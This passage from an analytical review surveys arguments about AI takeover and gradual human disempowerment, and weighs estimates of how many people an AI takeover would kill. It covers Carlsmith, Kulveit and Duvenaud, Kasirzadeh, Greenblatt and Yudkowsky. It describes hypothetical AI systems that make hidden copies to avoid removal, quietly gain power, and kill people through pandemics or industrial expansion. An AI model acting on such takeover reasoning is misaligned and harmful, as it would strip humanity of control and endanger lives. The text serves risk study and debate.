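The paper also describes how a regime could keep its aims from drifting by storing copies of its original AI systems and consulting a fresh copy whenever it faced a hard decision. The paper concludes that such a regime could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

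This is a claim about what is feasible, and the paper assumes that someone has learned how to give AI systems stable goals. AI systems that took over because their developers had failed to do this might also fail with their own successors, and their goals might change over time. But that alone wouldn't return power to humans, since one set of AI rulers could replace another indefinitely.

### The last chance to act

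When other technologies cause a bad enough accident, companies recall products, governments pass laws, and people usually get to try again. Carlsmith expects some of this with AI. A company might notice a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shut it down, and people might later contain much more serious failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, he writes, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas AI systems that wanted power would be working against the people trying to stop them.

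All these corrections depend on people having the power to make them. This is the main reason for counting loss of control as the decisive event, and it applies even to someone who thinks extinction is far worse. Bales notes that people who care about humanity's continued existence now make many of the decisions that affect it. A takeover by AI systems without that concern would remove this safeguard. The systems might never kill anyone, but if they decided to, people could no longer prevent it.

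It is less clear when the last chance would come. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that puts it before developers switch on a superintelligence. On this view, if they have not solved alignment by then, nobody will ever be able to regain control of the system or change its goals.

Carlsmith's account allows for a longer struggle. People might compromise with AI systems they could no longer remove, for example because the systems had made too many hidden copies of themselves. He thinks things would be dire by then. Sharing power might not last, since the AI systems would still have reason to seek more.

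Counting only AI takeover would leave out more than half of the risk of irreversible damage in Christiano's 2023 estimates, or 24 of 46 percentage points. The omitted outcomes include wars fought with new weapons and dystopias that people build for themselves, and keeping AI systems under control would not be enough to prevent either.

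## The case that control can be lost gradually

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025, conference version) argues that people could permanently lose their influence even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions partly by giving them instructions, such as by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence often keeps institutions roughly in line with what people want.

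Their argument can be laid out in six steps, each of which assumes something.

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, consent and attention. This assumes that need matters a lot compared with law, habit and conscience.
2. AI removes the need. This assumes that AI can replace people in nearly every role, including management and policing, and that institutions that keep people on lose out to competitors that don't.
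3. Voting and consumer choice weaken as well. This assumes that formal rights lose much of their force when the people who hold them have nothing to withhold.
4. Losses in the economy, culture and the state speed one another up. This assumes that nothing pushes back equally hard.
5. People can't get their influence back. This assumes that no later government, revolt or international agreement could restore it.
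6. The result is an existential catastrophe. Like Carlsmith's last premise, this is a value judgement.

David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, sees the history of democracy as evidence for the first step. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that Western states had treated their citizens well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". In his view, countries that educated people and gave them political power ended up with better armies and more productive economies.

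Pensioners are a difficult case for this theory, since states look after them without needing their work. Duvenaud could reply that pensioners vote, and that they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. No state has yet been able to do without all of its citizens, so we don't know how such a state would treat them.

### The economy, culture and the state

In the economy, people lose influence first as workers and then as customers. Companies make what people with money will buy, so a household that loses its wages also loses its small influence over what companies produce. Duvenaud expects the early years to feel good because nearly everything would get cheaper. Households could live better than ever even as companies devoted a shrinking share of their output to them.

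*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, though critical, praises the point about culture. Cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. A religion that forbade farming, for example, would have died out because its followers would have starved. Once AI does the farming, ideas that harm people can spread without that limit, and AI systems may produce many of them.

In politics, Duvenaud expects elected officials to rely on AI advisers. This works well at first, because well-advised politicians represent their voters better. Later in this scenario, every party promises to protect jobs, but none has a workable way to do it. Voters vote out one government after another without getting the policy they voted for.

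These losses reinforce each other. People with less money have less political influence, and a government that ignores them may let companies automate faster. If most of what people read and watch comes from AI systems, they may also come to see these changes as normal.

### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a government raises 100 units of tax a year, 80 from wages and workers' spending and 20 from company profits. A general strike that wipes out a quarter of the year's wages costs the government 20 units, so it has a good reason to negotiate. It also has a financial reason to look after people. If spending 10 units on extra schooling eventually raises wage taxes by 15, the government gains 5.

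Now suppose AI does most of the work, and the government raises 95 units from AI companies and 5 from wages. The same strike costs it 1.25 units. If the extra schooling raises wage taxes by the same proportion as before, it brings in less than 1 unit. But if AI companies moved a tenth of their business abroad, the government would lose 9.5 units, nearly eight times what the strike costs. Even officials who wished everyone well would listen to the companies first.

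Citizens of this state can still vote, and they might vote themselves a generous income from the companies' taxes. Norway gets much of its public revenue from oil and gas and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals and drive its trains.

Duvenaud thinks such a state would also restrict protest. Today most people have jobs and can't block roads all day, and governments have to let them move freely so they can get to work. If 30 or 40 percent of people had nothing but free time, he said, a state that tolerated protest as it does now would collapse. Wiblin said this seemed to be in tension with the idea that people with free time and AI assistants should be more powerful activists than ever. Duvenaud agreed that they would be, and said this power would provoke the crackdown.

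If the people who own the AI companies stayed in charge, the outcome would be closer to a human takeover than to the disempowerment of humanity. Duvenaud doubts that ownership would protect them for long. The English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution, and absolute monarchs became figureheads. These examples show that owners can lose power, but in both cases other people gained it.

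### Why people might not get their influence back

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives one reason to expect the loss to last. Institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it where they can, until people lack the expertise and social standing to challenge AI decisions. For example, a benefits office might let AI systems decide every claim. The officials who used to do this would retire, and twenty years later nobody on the staff would be able to tell whether a decision was wrong.

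People can relearn skills, though, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating a long loss as permanent. They distinguish people's influence at a given moment from the probability that people will keep or regain it. Influence could be very low while the chance of recovery was still good, and a failure to recover by a particular date would not prove that recovery was impossible.

The argument itself contains a better reason to think the loss would be permanent, which is that people whom AI has fully replaced have nothing left to withhold. But permanence is harder to establish here than for an AI takeover, in which AI systems would actively defend their position. In gradual disempowerment, the AI systems may still be obedient, and competition keeps people from regaining control. A country that put people back in charge would grow more slowly than its rivals and might fall behind in weapons.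 In principle, an agreement among the main powers could end that competition, so calling the loss permanent assumes that governments will never reach one.

### From lost influence to death

Duvenaud described to Wiblin how permanent disempowerment might eventually kill people. In his scenario, people live in luxury for a long time while the AI economy keeps doubling, until some basic resource, perhaps land or energy, becomes scarce again. A family living on an acre then looks "criminally decadent", because the same acre could support millions of digital minds that the rest of society considers more deserving.

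Some people might become unable to pay for the land and energy they need. Suppose incomes double every ten years while the price of these necessities quadruples. A family that starts out spending 5 percent of its income on them spends 10 percent after ten years and 80 percent after forty. A few years later it can't afford enough of them to live, although its income is more than sixteen times what it was at the start.

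Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep a small share of the wealth forever. A small share might be plenty, since keeping people alive would cost a vast economy very little. Landowners could also keep living on their land however expensive it became, so extinction by this route requires property rights to fail even for the rich. Sienicki and Sienicki add that human populations are scattered and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody would survive anywhere.

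Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is a mixture, in which gradual disempowerment gets partway before alignment fails or AI systems take over more quickly. This seems a more plausible route to extinction than rising land prices, because people who had already handed over the economy and the army would be poorly placed to stop a takeover.

### Collapse instead of replacement

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow route, which doesn't require AI to be better than people at anything in particular. The paper contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

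Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Society still functions when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate, and governments are too busy with their own crises to organize a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

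| | Decisive | Accumulative | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems that each do limited damage | Many AI systems that do people's work |
| Why it spreads | The system gains resources and uses them to gain more | Each disruption leaves society less able to absorb the next | Competition rewards replacing people |
| How it ends | Extinction or an unrecoverable loss | A collapse after some trigger | A working civilization that people no longer steer |

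In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people lose control because their institutions break down. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which institutions may work better than ever but serve someone or something else. A society could look safe from one outcome while heading for the other. For example, frequent blackouts and bank failures would be evidence for Kasirzadeh's scenario, but a country could lose its influence over AI without either.

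Sienicki and Sienicki provide a way to keep the two apart in a risk estimate. Let E be an existential outcome and C a catastrophe on the scale of civilization. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E without C)

Kasirzadeh's route belongs in the first term, and gradual disempowerment belongs mostly in the second. An analyst who adds up only the risks from disasters assumes, perhaps unintentionally, that the second term is zero.

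Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity or permanently ruining its future. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors would never rebuild, and the world did recover from the economic shock of COVID-19. Her case for a permanent collapse is therefore weaker than her case for a severe but temporary one.

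Kasirzadeh also quotes Ord's remark that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". The collapse she describes has a trigger that might count as such a moment. Gradual disempowerment may not have one, so Ord's remark, taken literally, would exclude it however bad the result.

### Would people let it happen?

The most detailed criticism of both accounts is Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He argues that they treat technology as the force that moves history and people as onlookers. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which inventors open a door and other people decide whether to walk through it. He also says that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process.

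Much of that feedback comes from what people believe. If customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Belief can also make a forecast wrong. People who expect AI to disempower them may organize and prevent it.

Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. He sees early forms of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to poison training data, and strikes in which American screenwriters demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the weavers were. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and radicals whom it has displaced.

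Jedlička also doubts that the process would be uniform across the world. Early decisions can fix a technology's course for a long time, as when a British law of 1846 settled which gauge railways would use. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States relies largely on voluntary measures. He therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results, which would make a worldwide loss of influence less likely.

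Individuals would react differently too. In one experiment he cites, children bonded within days with robots that offered touch and warmth, and took comfort from them when their mothers were away. People who grow up with such machines might welcome a larger role for AI. Others might feel that AI was taking their freedom and fight to get it back, which psychologists call reactance.

Jedlička calls the possible result a "social singularity", in which people so strongly expect AI to cross some threshold that their response redirects AI development before that happens. In a technological singularity, AI itself transforms society by crossing the threshold.

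All this makes a smooth, unopposed loss of control less believable. Jedlička is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose scenario includes riots, wars and citizens resisting surveillance. But in her account, resistance makes matters worse because it leads governments to watch people more closely.

Kulveit and colleagues could make the stronger reply that resistance also needs leverage. Striking screenwriters had leverage because studios needed their scripts. If studios can get equally good scripts from AI, a strike costs them nothing. The Luddites were numerous and angry, but Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Resistance therefore has to succeed while employers and governments still depend on people.

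Some of Jedlička's mechanisms would actually promote disempowerment. Early decisions that are hard to undo could lock in bad arrangements as well as good ones, and affection for AI companions might weaken opposition. He concedes that a failed uprising could entrench the status quo, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. His critique is a good reason to think gradual disempowerment less likely, and to expect more violence if it happens, but it doesn't rule it out.

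### Redistribution and loyal AI

A common objection is that governments could tax AI companies and share out the money. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Jan Kulveit, writing for himself and not his co-authors, calls this kind of answer a shell game. The critic responds to people's loss of economic power by relying on the state to support them. But the state may also stop needing people, so the critic still has to explain why it would keep paying. That is a fair demand, though the critic can meet it if people secure their share early, in law or through ownership, while they still have leverage.

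AI systems could also defend the people who use them, for example if everyone had a loyal assistant that explained what governments were doing and argued on its user's behalf. Duvenaud responds, in the interview with Wiblin, that competition would continue even if each person's AI were perfectly loyal. An assistant can tell a shop owner that replacing the staff will help to ruin the town, but also that the shop will close otherwise. If most people live on payments from the state, each assistant will argue for its own user's share at the expense of everyone else's.

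Loyal assistants might still help people make agreements they couldn't make before. If every shop owner in town would rather keep human staff as long as the others did too, their assistants could negotiate an agreement to do so. Duvenaud himself hopes that AI can improve institutions in this way. This is the objection's strongest point, and it depends on whether AI improves cooperation faster than it makes people unnecessary.

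Chin and colleagues raise a different doubt, suggesting that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. Someone who no longer works, and understands little of how the economy runs, still has control in this sense if they can get the results they want.

Others accept that people would lose power but deny that this would be so bad. Commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett argued that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. His main example is the aristocracy, which lost influence through the Industrial Revolution without most people regretting it. Duvenaud uses the same example as a warning because he looks at the decline from the aristocrats' side, while Barnett looks at it from everyone else's. The comparison is reassuring only if whoever gains from humanity's decline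 is as deserving as the factory workers and merchants who gained from the aristocracy's.

A commenter on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* called the process a problem, but "not really an existential threat by itself". Someone could hold this view while accepting the first four steps of the argument and rejecting the fifth or sixth.

### Trying to measure it

Researchers don't yet agree on what to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even for military AI, where the question is narrower, there is still no formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Small losses of human control might go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority.

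For a single person, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formula. It imagines someone who takes advice from an AI system and defines their disempowerment at time t as

Dis(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

V(alone) is how well the person could have done without any adviser, and E[V(t)] is the expected value of what they end up doing after taking the adviser's advice. Both use the goals the person had at the start. If someone could have reached 60 points alone and can expect 45 with the adviser, their disempowerment is the difference, 15. A helpful adviser lowers the figure. The paper doesn't model how an adviser might change what the person wants, although such changes are a large part of the argument about culture.

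*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real behaviour. Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas worked on both this study and the gradual disempowerment paper. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions.

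Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 a day. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages in full, and Claude told them how many hours to wait before replying.

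Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.018 percent of conversations, users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that went against their own values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider their rates of actual harm a lower limit, because most people who regret following advice have no reason to tell the chatbot.

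Among conversations that users gave feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment seemed to rise. The researchers don't know why, and they note that different people may have been giving feedback. Users also rated conversations with this potential more highly than average. If people like the chatbots that take over their decisions, consumer choice won't correct the problem and may make it worse.

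But none of this measures humanity's influence over its institutions. Sharma and colleagues studied whether a conversation might lead someone away from the facts or their own values, and they describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than anything they measured. A person could let Claude write all their love letters and still go on strike or vote out a government. Someone who never used a chatbot could lose their job to one, along with whatever influence the job gave them.

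They do suggest a link between the two. Teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone before AI systems compete with people directly. If the teams win because they are faster, and their members have stopped checking the work against their own values, more and more of the economy will serve aims that nobody fully holds. This is plausible, but the study found the least potential for disempowerment in software and other technical work, where AI is already heavily used.

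Figures on how much work people still direct are just as hard to interpret. A company's employees might go from directing 90 percent of its tasks to 10 percent without anyone losing control, if managers could see what the AI systems were doing and take the work back. People could also lose control while the figure stayed at 90 percent, if employees approved whatever the AI systems proposed. A more informative measure would be how often people get their way when they disagree with an AI system.

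## Whether losing control would mean that people die

Carlsmith would call an AI takeover a catastrophe even if nobody died, while MIRI expects a takeover to kill everyone. They disagree partly about what matters and partly about the factual question of how many people AI systems would kill if they took over.

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research addresses this question in a post on its blog, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He guesses that a takeover would kill about 50 percent of the people now alive, on average, and would have about a 25 percent chance of causing extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and he doubts that the answer should change what anyone does. He first wrote them to argue with someone whose estimates were much lower, but since Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, they have mostly served as a reply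 to people whose estimates are much higher.

### Takeover, death and extinction in Greenblatt's sense

Greenblatt defines a takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power while acting egregiously against their developers' intentions and not under some other group's control. He excludes AI systems that acquire power by trading with people and mostly keep their agreements. His death rates therefore don't apply to the peaceful takeovers that Carlsmith imagined, or to gradual disempowerment.

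His broad definition of death includes changing someone without their informed consent until they are effectively a different person, for example if an AI system rewired everyone's brain to make them approve of it. It also includes uploading (scanning a brain and running it as software), unless the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection.

Extinction means that the takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years. A world whose only survivors live contentedly as software would not count as extinction. For readers who think that a software copy of a dead person is not a survivor, the 25 percent figure is too low.

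### Deaths during the takeover

AI systems might kill people to improve their chances of taking control. A system only slightly more capable than humanity would be vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and rival AI systems, and an engineered pandemic would remove most of those threats at once. A far more capable system could leave people alive with little risk to itself. Greenblatt therefore expects weaker AI systems to kill a larger share of people. Failed takeover attempts could also be deadly, and the more rogue systems there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them would benefit from mass death. On the other hand, a system that spared people might keep useful human allies for a while.

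He estimates that the takeover itself would kill about 25 percent of people in expectation, with a 5 percent chance of extinction, assuming that industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone.

One reason Greenblatt doesn't give a higher estimate is that coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's population. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, several commenters objected that coup leaders limit the killing because they want people to rule over, and that AI systems wouldn't want this. Greenblatt replied that rulers who live off mineral wealth need very few citizens. But those rulers still need foreign buyers, as another commenter pointed out, and a massacre can bring sanctions. Coups are therefore weak evidence about AI systems that need neither citizens nor foreign buyers.

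Greenblatt's better argument is that killing people may not help an AI system much. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, AI systems kill large numbers of people only at the end, when it makes almost no difference to their chances of success. Killing them sooner would have risked a stronger response while the systems were still quietly gaining power. It is also not obvious that killing 90 percent of people would help an AI system more than killing 30 percent. When a commenter suggested that an AI system might set off a nuclear war, Greenblatt guessed that even a large exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

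### Deaths from industrial expansion

Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that runaway industrial growth after a takeover would kill everyone if the AI systems had no reason to keep people alive. He disagrees with them about how likely the systems are to have such a reason, and he thinks a very small one would usually be enough for people to survive.

Sparing people would mainly delay an AI system. It could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then continue expanding. Greenblatt expects the delay to be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. The delay would matter because the universe is expanding and galaxies keep moving out of reach, but he thinks the system would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources it could ever use. Leaving the Earth in good condition would require more, though probably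 still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as software might require about a trillionth.

Christiano made a similar point in 2023, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He estimated that a trillionth of humanity's resources was about $100 a year, and said that people would give up far more than that for the environment, or out of respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thought the chance that a takeover would kill billions was closer to 50 percent than 99 percent.

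An AI system might care this much because it learned from human writing. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares humanity to a civilization of intelligent octopuses, which people probably wouldn't let die out if they could save it safely and with very few resources. The essay adds that most species people endanger today take a lot of resources to protect, and that farm animals suffer because people profit from them. Neither would be true of humans under a superintelligence. The essay therefore considers survival without power likely, but allows that people could die out before AI systems had an overwhelming advantage.

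An AI system might also spare people because someone else would reward it for doing so. It might one day meet aliens who cared about humanity, or it might predict that such beings exist and would do something it values in return. The second idea, a bargain between parties who never make contact, is called acausal trade.

Greenblatt gives three reasons why slight concern might still not save people.

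- Impatience. An AI system might value the near future so highly that a month's delay felt expensive. Such a system would also have less reason to take over, if much of what it wanted would lose its value before it had won, and more reason to accept a deal with humans.
- Competition. Suppose several AI systems are racing to expand and each doubles its factories every month. One that pauses for a month to build shelters ends up half the size of its rivals. The price of mercy is then half of everything it has, unless the systems can agree to pause together.
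- Neglect. People and organizations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, however cheap those are. An AI system might mildly prefer that humans survive and never get around to doing anything about it.

He puts the chance that an AI system has at least slight concern for people, or an outside incentive to spare them, at 85 percent, and the chance that this doesn't suffice at 20 percent. The chance that people get through industrial expansion is then

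0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

or about 70 percent. He also sees perhaps a 30 percent chance that an AI system would devote more than a thousandth of its resources to keeping people alive, which would overcome most of the obstacles. Allowing for this cuts the 20 percent to 15 and raises the result to 72 percent. Some AI systems might not want to expand quickly at all, so he ends up with about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

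### Deaths from a wish to kill, and the total

AI systems might also have goals that involve killing people, or doing something to them that amounts to killing. Humans feature so heavily in training that a misaligned system could end up with odd preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, partly because a system that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans alive at the time.

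| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industrial expansion doesn't cause it | About 25% of people in expectation |
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people in expectation |
| A wish to kill | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths |

The chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of takeovers, he estimates that about 35 percent of people die on average. The expected share of people killed is therefore

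25% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%

which he rounds to 50. This is an average over very different futures, and he isn't predicting that half of humanity would die.

### Would an AI system pay even a tiny price?

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI wouldn't keep people alive just because doing so took few resources. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of their book's online supplement, they note that you could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, but you don't. Eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts to stay alive, which is very little for a system that can harvest stars. They argue that the system would still use that energy for something else unless it cared more about people than about every other use for it.

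Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) argues that an AI system would not spare the Earth merely because doing so would require little sacrifice. If the system surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would reduce the energy it collected by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's wealth, then $170 billion, would be $77, and he would not send that to a stranger merely because he could afford to.

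These replies refute the claim that the size of the solar system makes humanity safe, but not Greenblatt's position. He already accepts that a completely indifferent AI system would kill everyone, and his disagreement with his critics is about the 85 percent.

A commenter on the Redwood Research post put this chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent, arguing that developers skilled enough to make an AI system care about people for their own sake would probably also have prevented the takeover. The commenter added that any concern left by a failed attempt would be distorted, and might lead the system to run crude simulations of humans who praise its work around the clock. If we use the commenter's figure and keep the rest of Greenblatt's first calculation, people survive industrial expansion in 8 to 12 percent of takeovers, instead of 68 percent.

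In the discussion under his notes, Greenblatt attributed perhaps 60 percent of his hope to trade and 40 percent to the AI systems' own concern. He put the chance that they would care enough by themselves at 35 percent in one comment and about 50 percent in another. Someone who gives no weight to trade with unseen aliens would therefore replace 85 percent with something between 35 and 50, which lowers the chance of getting through industrial expansion to between 28 and 40 percent.

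Another commenter doubted that an AI system with slight concern for humans would set aside a slight share of its resources for them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples. Even a tiny share would also be enormous in absolute terms. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts about 4 billion galaxies within reach, so a billionth of the total is four galaxies, and an AI system choosing between those and the Earth would probably choose the galaxies.

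Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of concern, one that makes someone give up a small part of what they have, however rich they turn out to be. He said that even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. That is true of people, but it isn't clear that AI training produces the same kind of concern. This seems the weakest step in his estimate, because everything he says about how little an AI would have to give up depends on it.

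The two sides agree more about some outcomes than one would expect from their headline numbers. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares agreed that AI systems might plausibly store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. He said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against humanity getting a small future on an asteroid turned into a computer, or in an alien zoo. But he would describe most routes to such a future as death, while Greenblatt would count some of the people who reached it as survivors.

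### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Another critic of Greenblatt's estimate accepts much of his approach but thinks a takeover would rarely kill an intermediate share of humanity. The critic argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and would either stop the AI system early or force it to destroy them. An outcome in which it killed billions by accident and then let the rest live would therefore be unstable. Defences also tend to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army protects civilians until it loses. Airliner accidents also tend towards the extremes, since most kill nobody and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

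This critic gives superintelligence a 63 percent chance of killing less than 1 percent of people and an 8 percent chance of killing between 1 and 99 percent. The remaining 29 percent covers both extinction and futures in which a tiny number of people survive in something like a zoo. These figures include futures without a takeover. If a takeover happens, the critic expects it to kill about 89 percent of people.

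If a takeover could only kill everyone or nobody, the expected share of people killed would equal the probability of extinction. Greenblatt puts the first at 50 percent and the second at 25 percent because he expects many takeovers to kill some people and spare others. The critic's argument is a good reason to bring the two estimates closer together, but it doesn't show which one should change. Airliner accidents suggest that outcomes cluster at the extremes, but they can't be used to estimate how often an AI takeover would kill everyone. An AI system strong enough to disarm people without killing them would have little to fear from their resistance.

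### What happened in comparable cases

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looks at how often roughly similar events have ended badly, rather than at what AI systems would want. Forecasters call these groups of similar events reference classes, and his for extinction include the effect of more intelligent species on other animals, known threats such as asteroids, earlier inventions that looked dangerous, and defective products. To estimate how much AI might control, he looks at the share of resources held by humans, by governments and companies, and by automation.

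The result depends heavily on which species count as newly intelligent. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven caused no extinctions. If all eight count, the average share of very large animal species lost falls to about 6 percent, and if all 450 or so primate species count, to about 0.1 percent.

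Across all his classes, the average chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 is between 0.03 and 4 percent, depending on the method of averaging. The average chance of a large loss of control, in which AI controls the resources humans now have, is much higher, between 16 and 26 percent. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, to lie somewhere between the two.

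Dividing one range by the other would not show how often a takeover ends in extinction, because the control figure is an expected share of resources. A result of 20 percent could mean a one-in-five chance that AI controls everything, or a certainty that it controls a fifth. In the second case, people might still be able to steer the future. One of the classes even counts what is held by governments and companies, which people still run.

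Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and asks readers to treat it as a starting point. Its extinction figures also include futures in which AI never takes over, so they can be very low even if a takeover would usually be deadly. The figures offer some support for treating extinction and loss of control as separate categories, but hardly any for a particular estimate of how deadly a takeover would be.

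### From takeover risk to extinction risk

Greenblatt's rates turn a probability of takeover into a probability of extinction. Suppose someone thinks there is a 35 percent chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years. Then

chance of extinction through takeover = 35% × 25% ≈ 9%

expected share of people killed = 35% × 50% = 17.5%

With 8.3 billion people alive, 17.5 percent is about 1.5 billion expected deaths. In the other 26 percentage points of takeover risk, at least some people survive but are disempowered. Someone who accepted the same 35 percent chance of takeover, but thought a takeover had a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, would put the chance of extinction at 31.5 percent. Two people who agree on the chance of takeover can therefore give extinction estimates that differ by more than a factor of three.

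The 9 percent is the chance that AI takes over within ten years and humanity then goes extinct, though Greenblatt allows 300 years for the last person to die. He imagines most of the deaths coming within a few years. The figure leaves out every other way AI could cause extinction, such as terrorists using an obedient system.

### What could change these numbers

Researchers could learn something about slight concern from existing AI systems by testing whether an AI agent gives up a little of its reward to avoid harming strangers when nobody has asked it to, and whether it still does so after further training. Asking the agent a short question wouldn't be enough. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* pointed out that a system might choose to preserve the Earth when asked for a quick answer but abandon it during a plan with thousands of steps, because each step is another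 chance to pick something it likes more. Even good results might not carry over to a superintelligence that had reconsidered its goals.

Other evidence could come from the pace of AI development. If many systems of similar strength appeared around the same time, races between them would be more likely, and so would deaths. If one system pulled far ahead, it would have less need to kill anyone. Engineers could also study how quickly industry could grow before its waste heat became deadly, and how long it would take to shelter everyone. It is hard to think of an observation that would settle whether aliens would pay for humanity's survival.

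Direct evidence is scarce because no AI system has taken over, and nobody could have recorded an earlier human extinction. The people best able to study the question also tend to think other work matters more. Soares confirmed in 2023 that he didn't think about it much, and Christiano's priorities hardly depended on the answer. When the forum's moderators featured Greenblatt's notes, he said it was a little depressing that there wasn't a better post on the topic.

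His estimates have changed considerably. In 2023 he estimated a one-in-three chance that a takeover would kill everyone, then revised his figures to only a 20 percent chance that it would kill more than 99 percent of people. In his 2025 notes, he put the chance of extinction at 25 percent. In the discussion that followed, he raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from 25 to about 35 percent, and put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at perhaps 25 percent. If he meant extinction from industrial expansion alone, his total would now be about a third, close to his original estimate. He attributed these changes to further thought, not new data.

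## Which outcome the risk estimates measure

Greenblatt's rates can turn a probability of takeover into a probability of extinction, but they don't apply to most of the figures that journalists and campaigners quote, which measure other outcomes. Some are probabilities of extinction, others are probabilities of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and several of the best known cover extinction and disempowerment together.

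### The AI Impacts surveys

The claim that AI researchers see a 5 percent chance of catastrophe comes from AI Impacts, an organization that surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) presents the 2023 survey. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part.

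AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about the worst outcomes. All three ask what probability they put on "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differ only in the cause and the time period.

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances", no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
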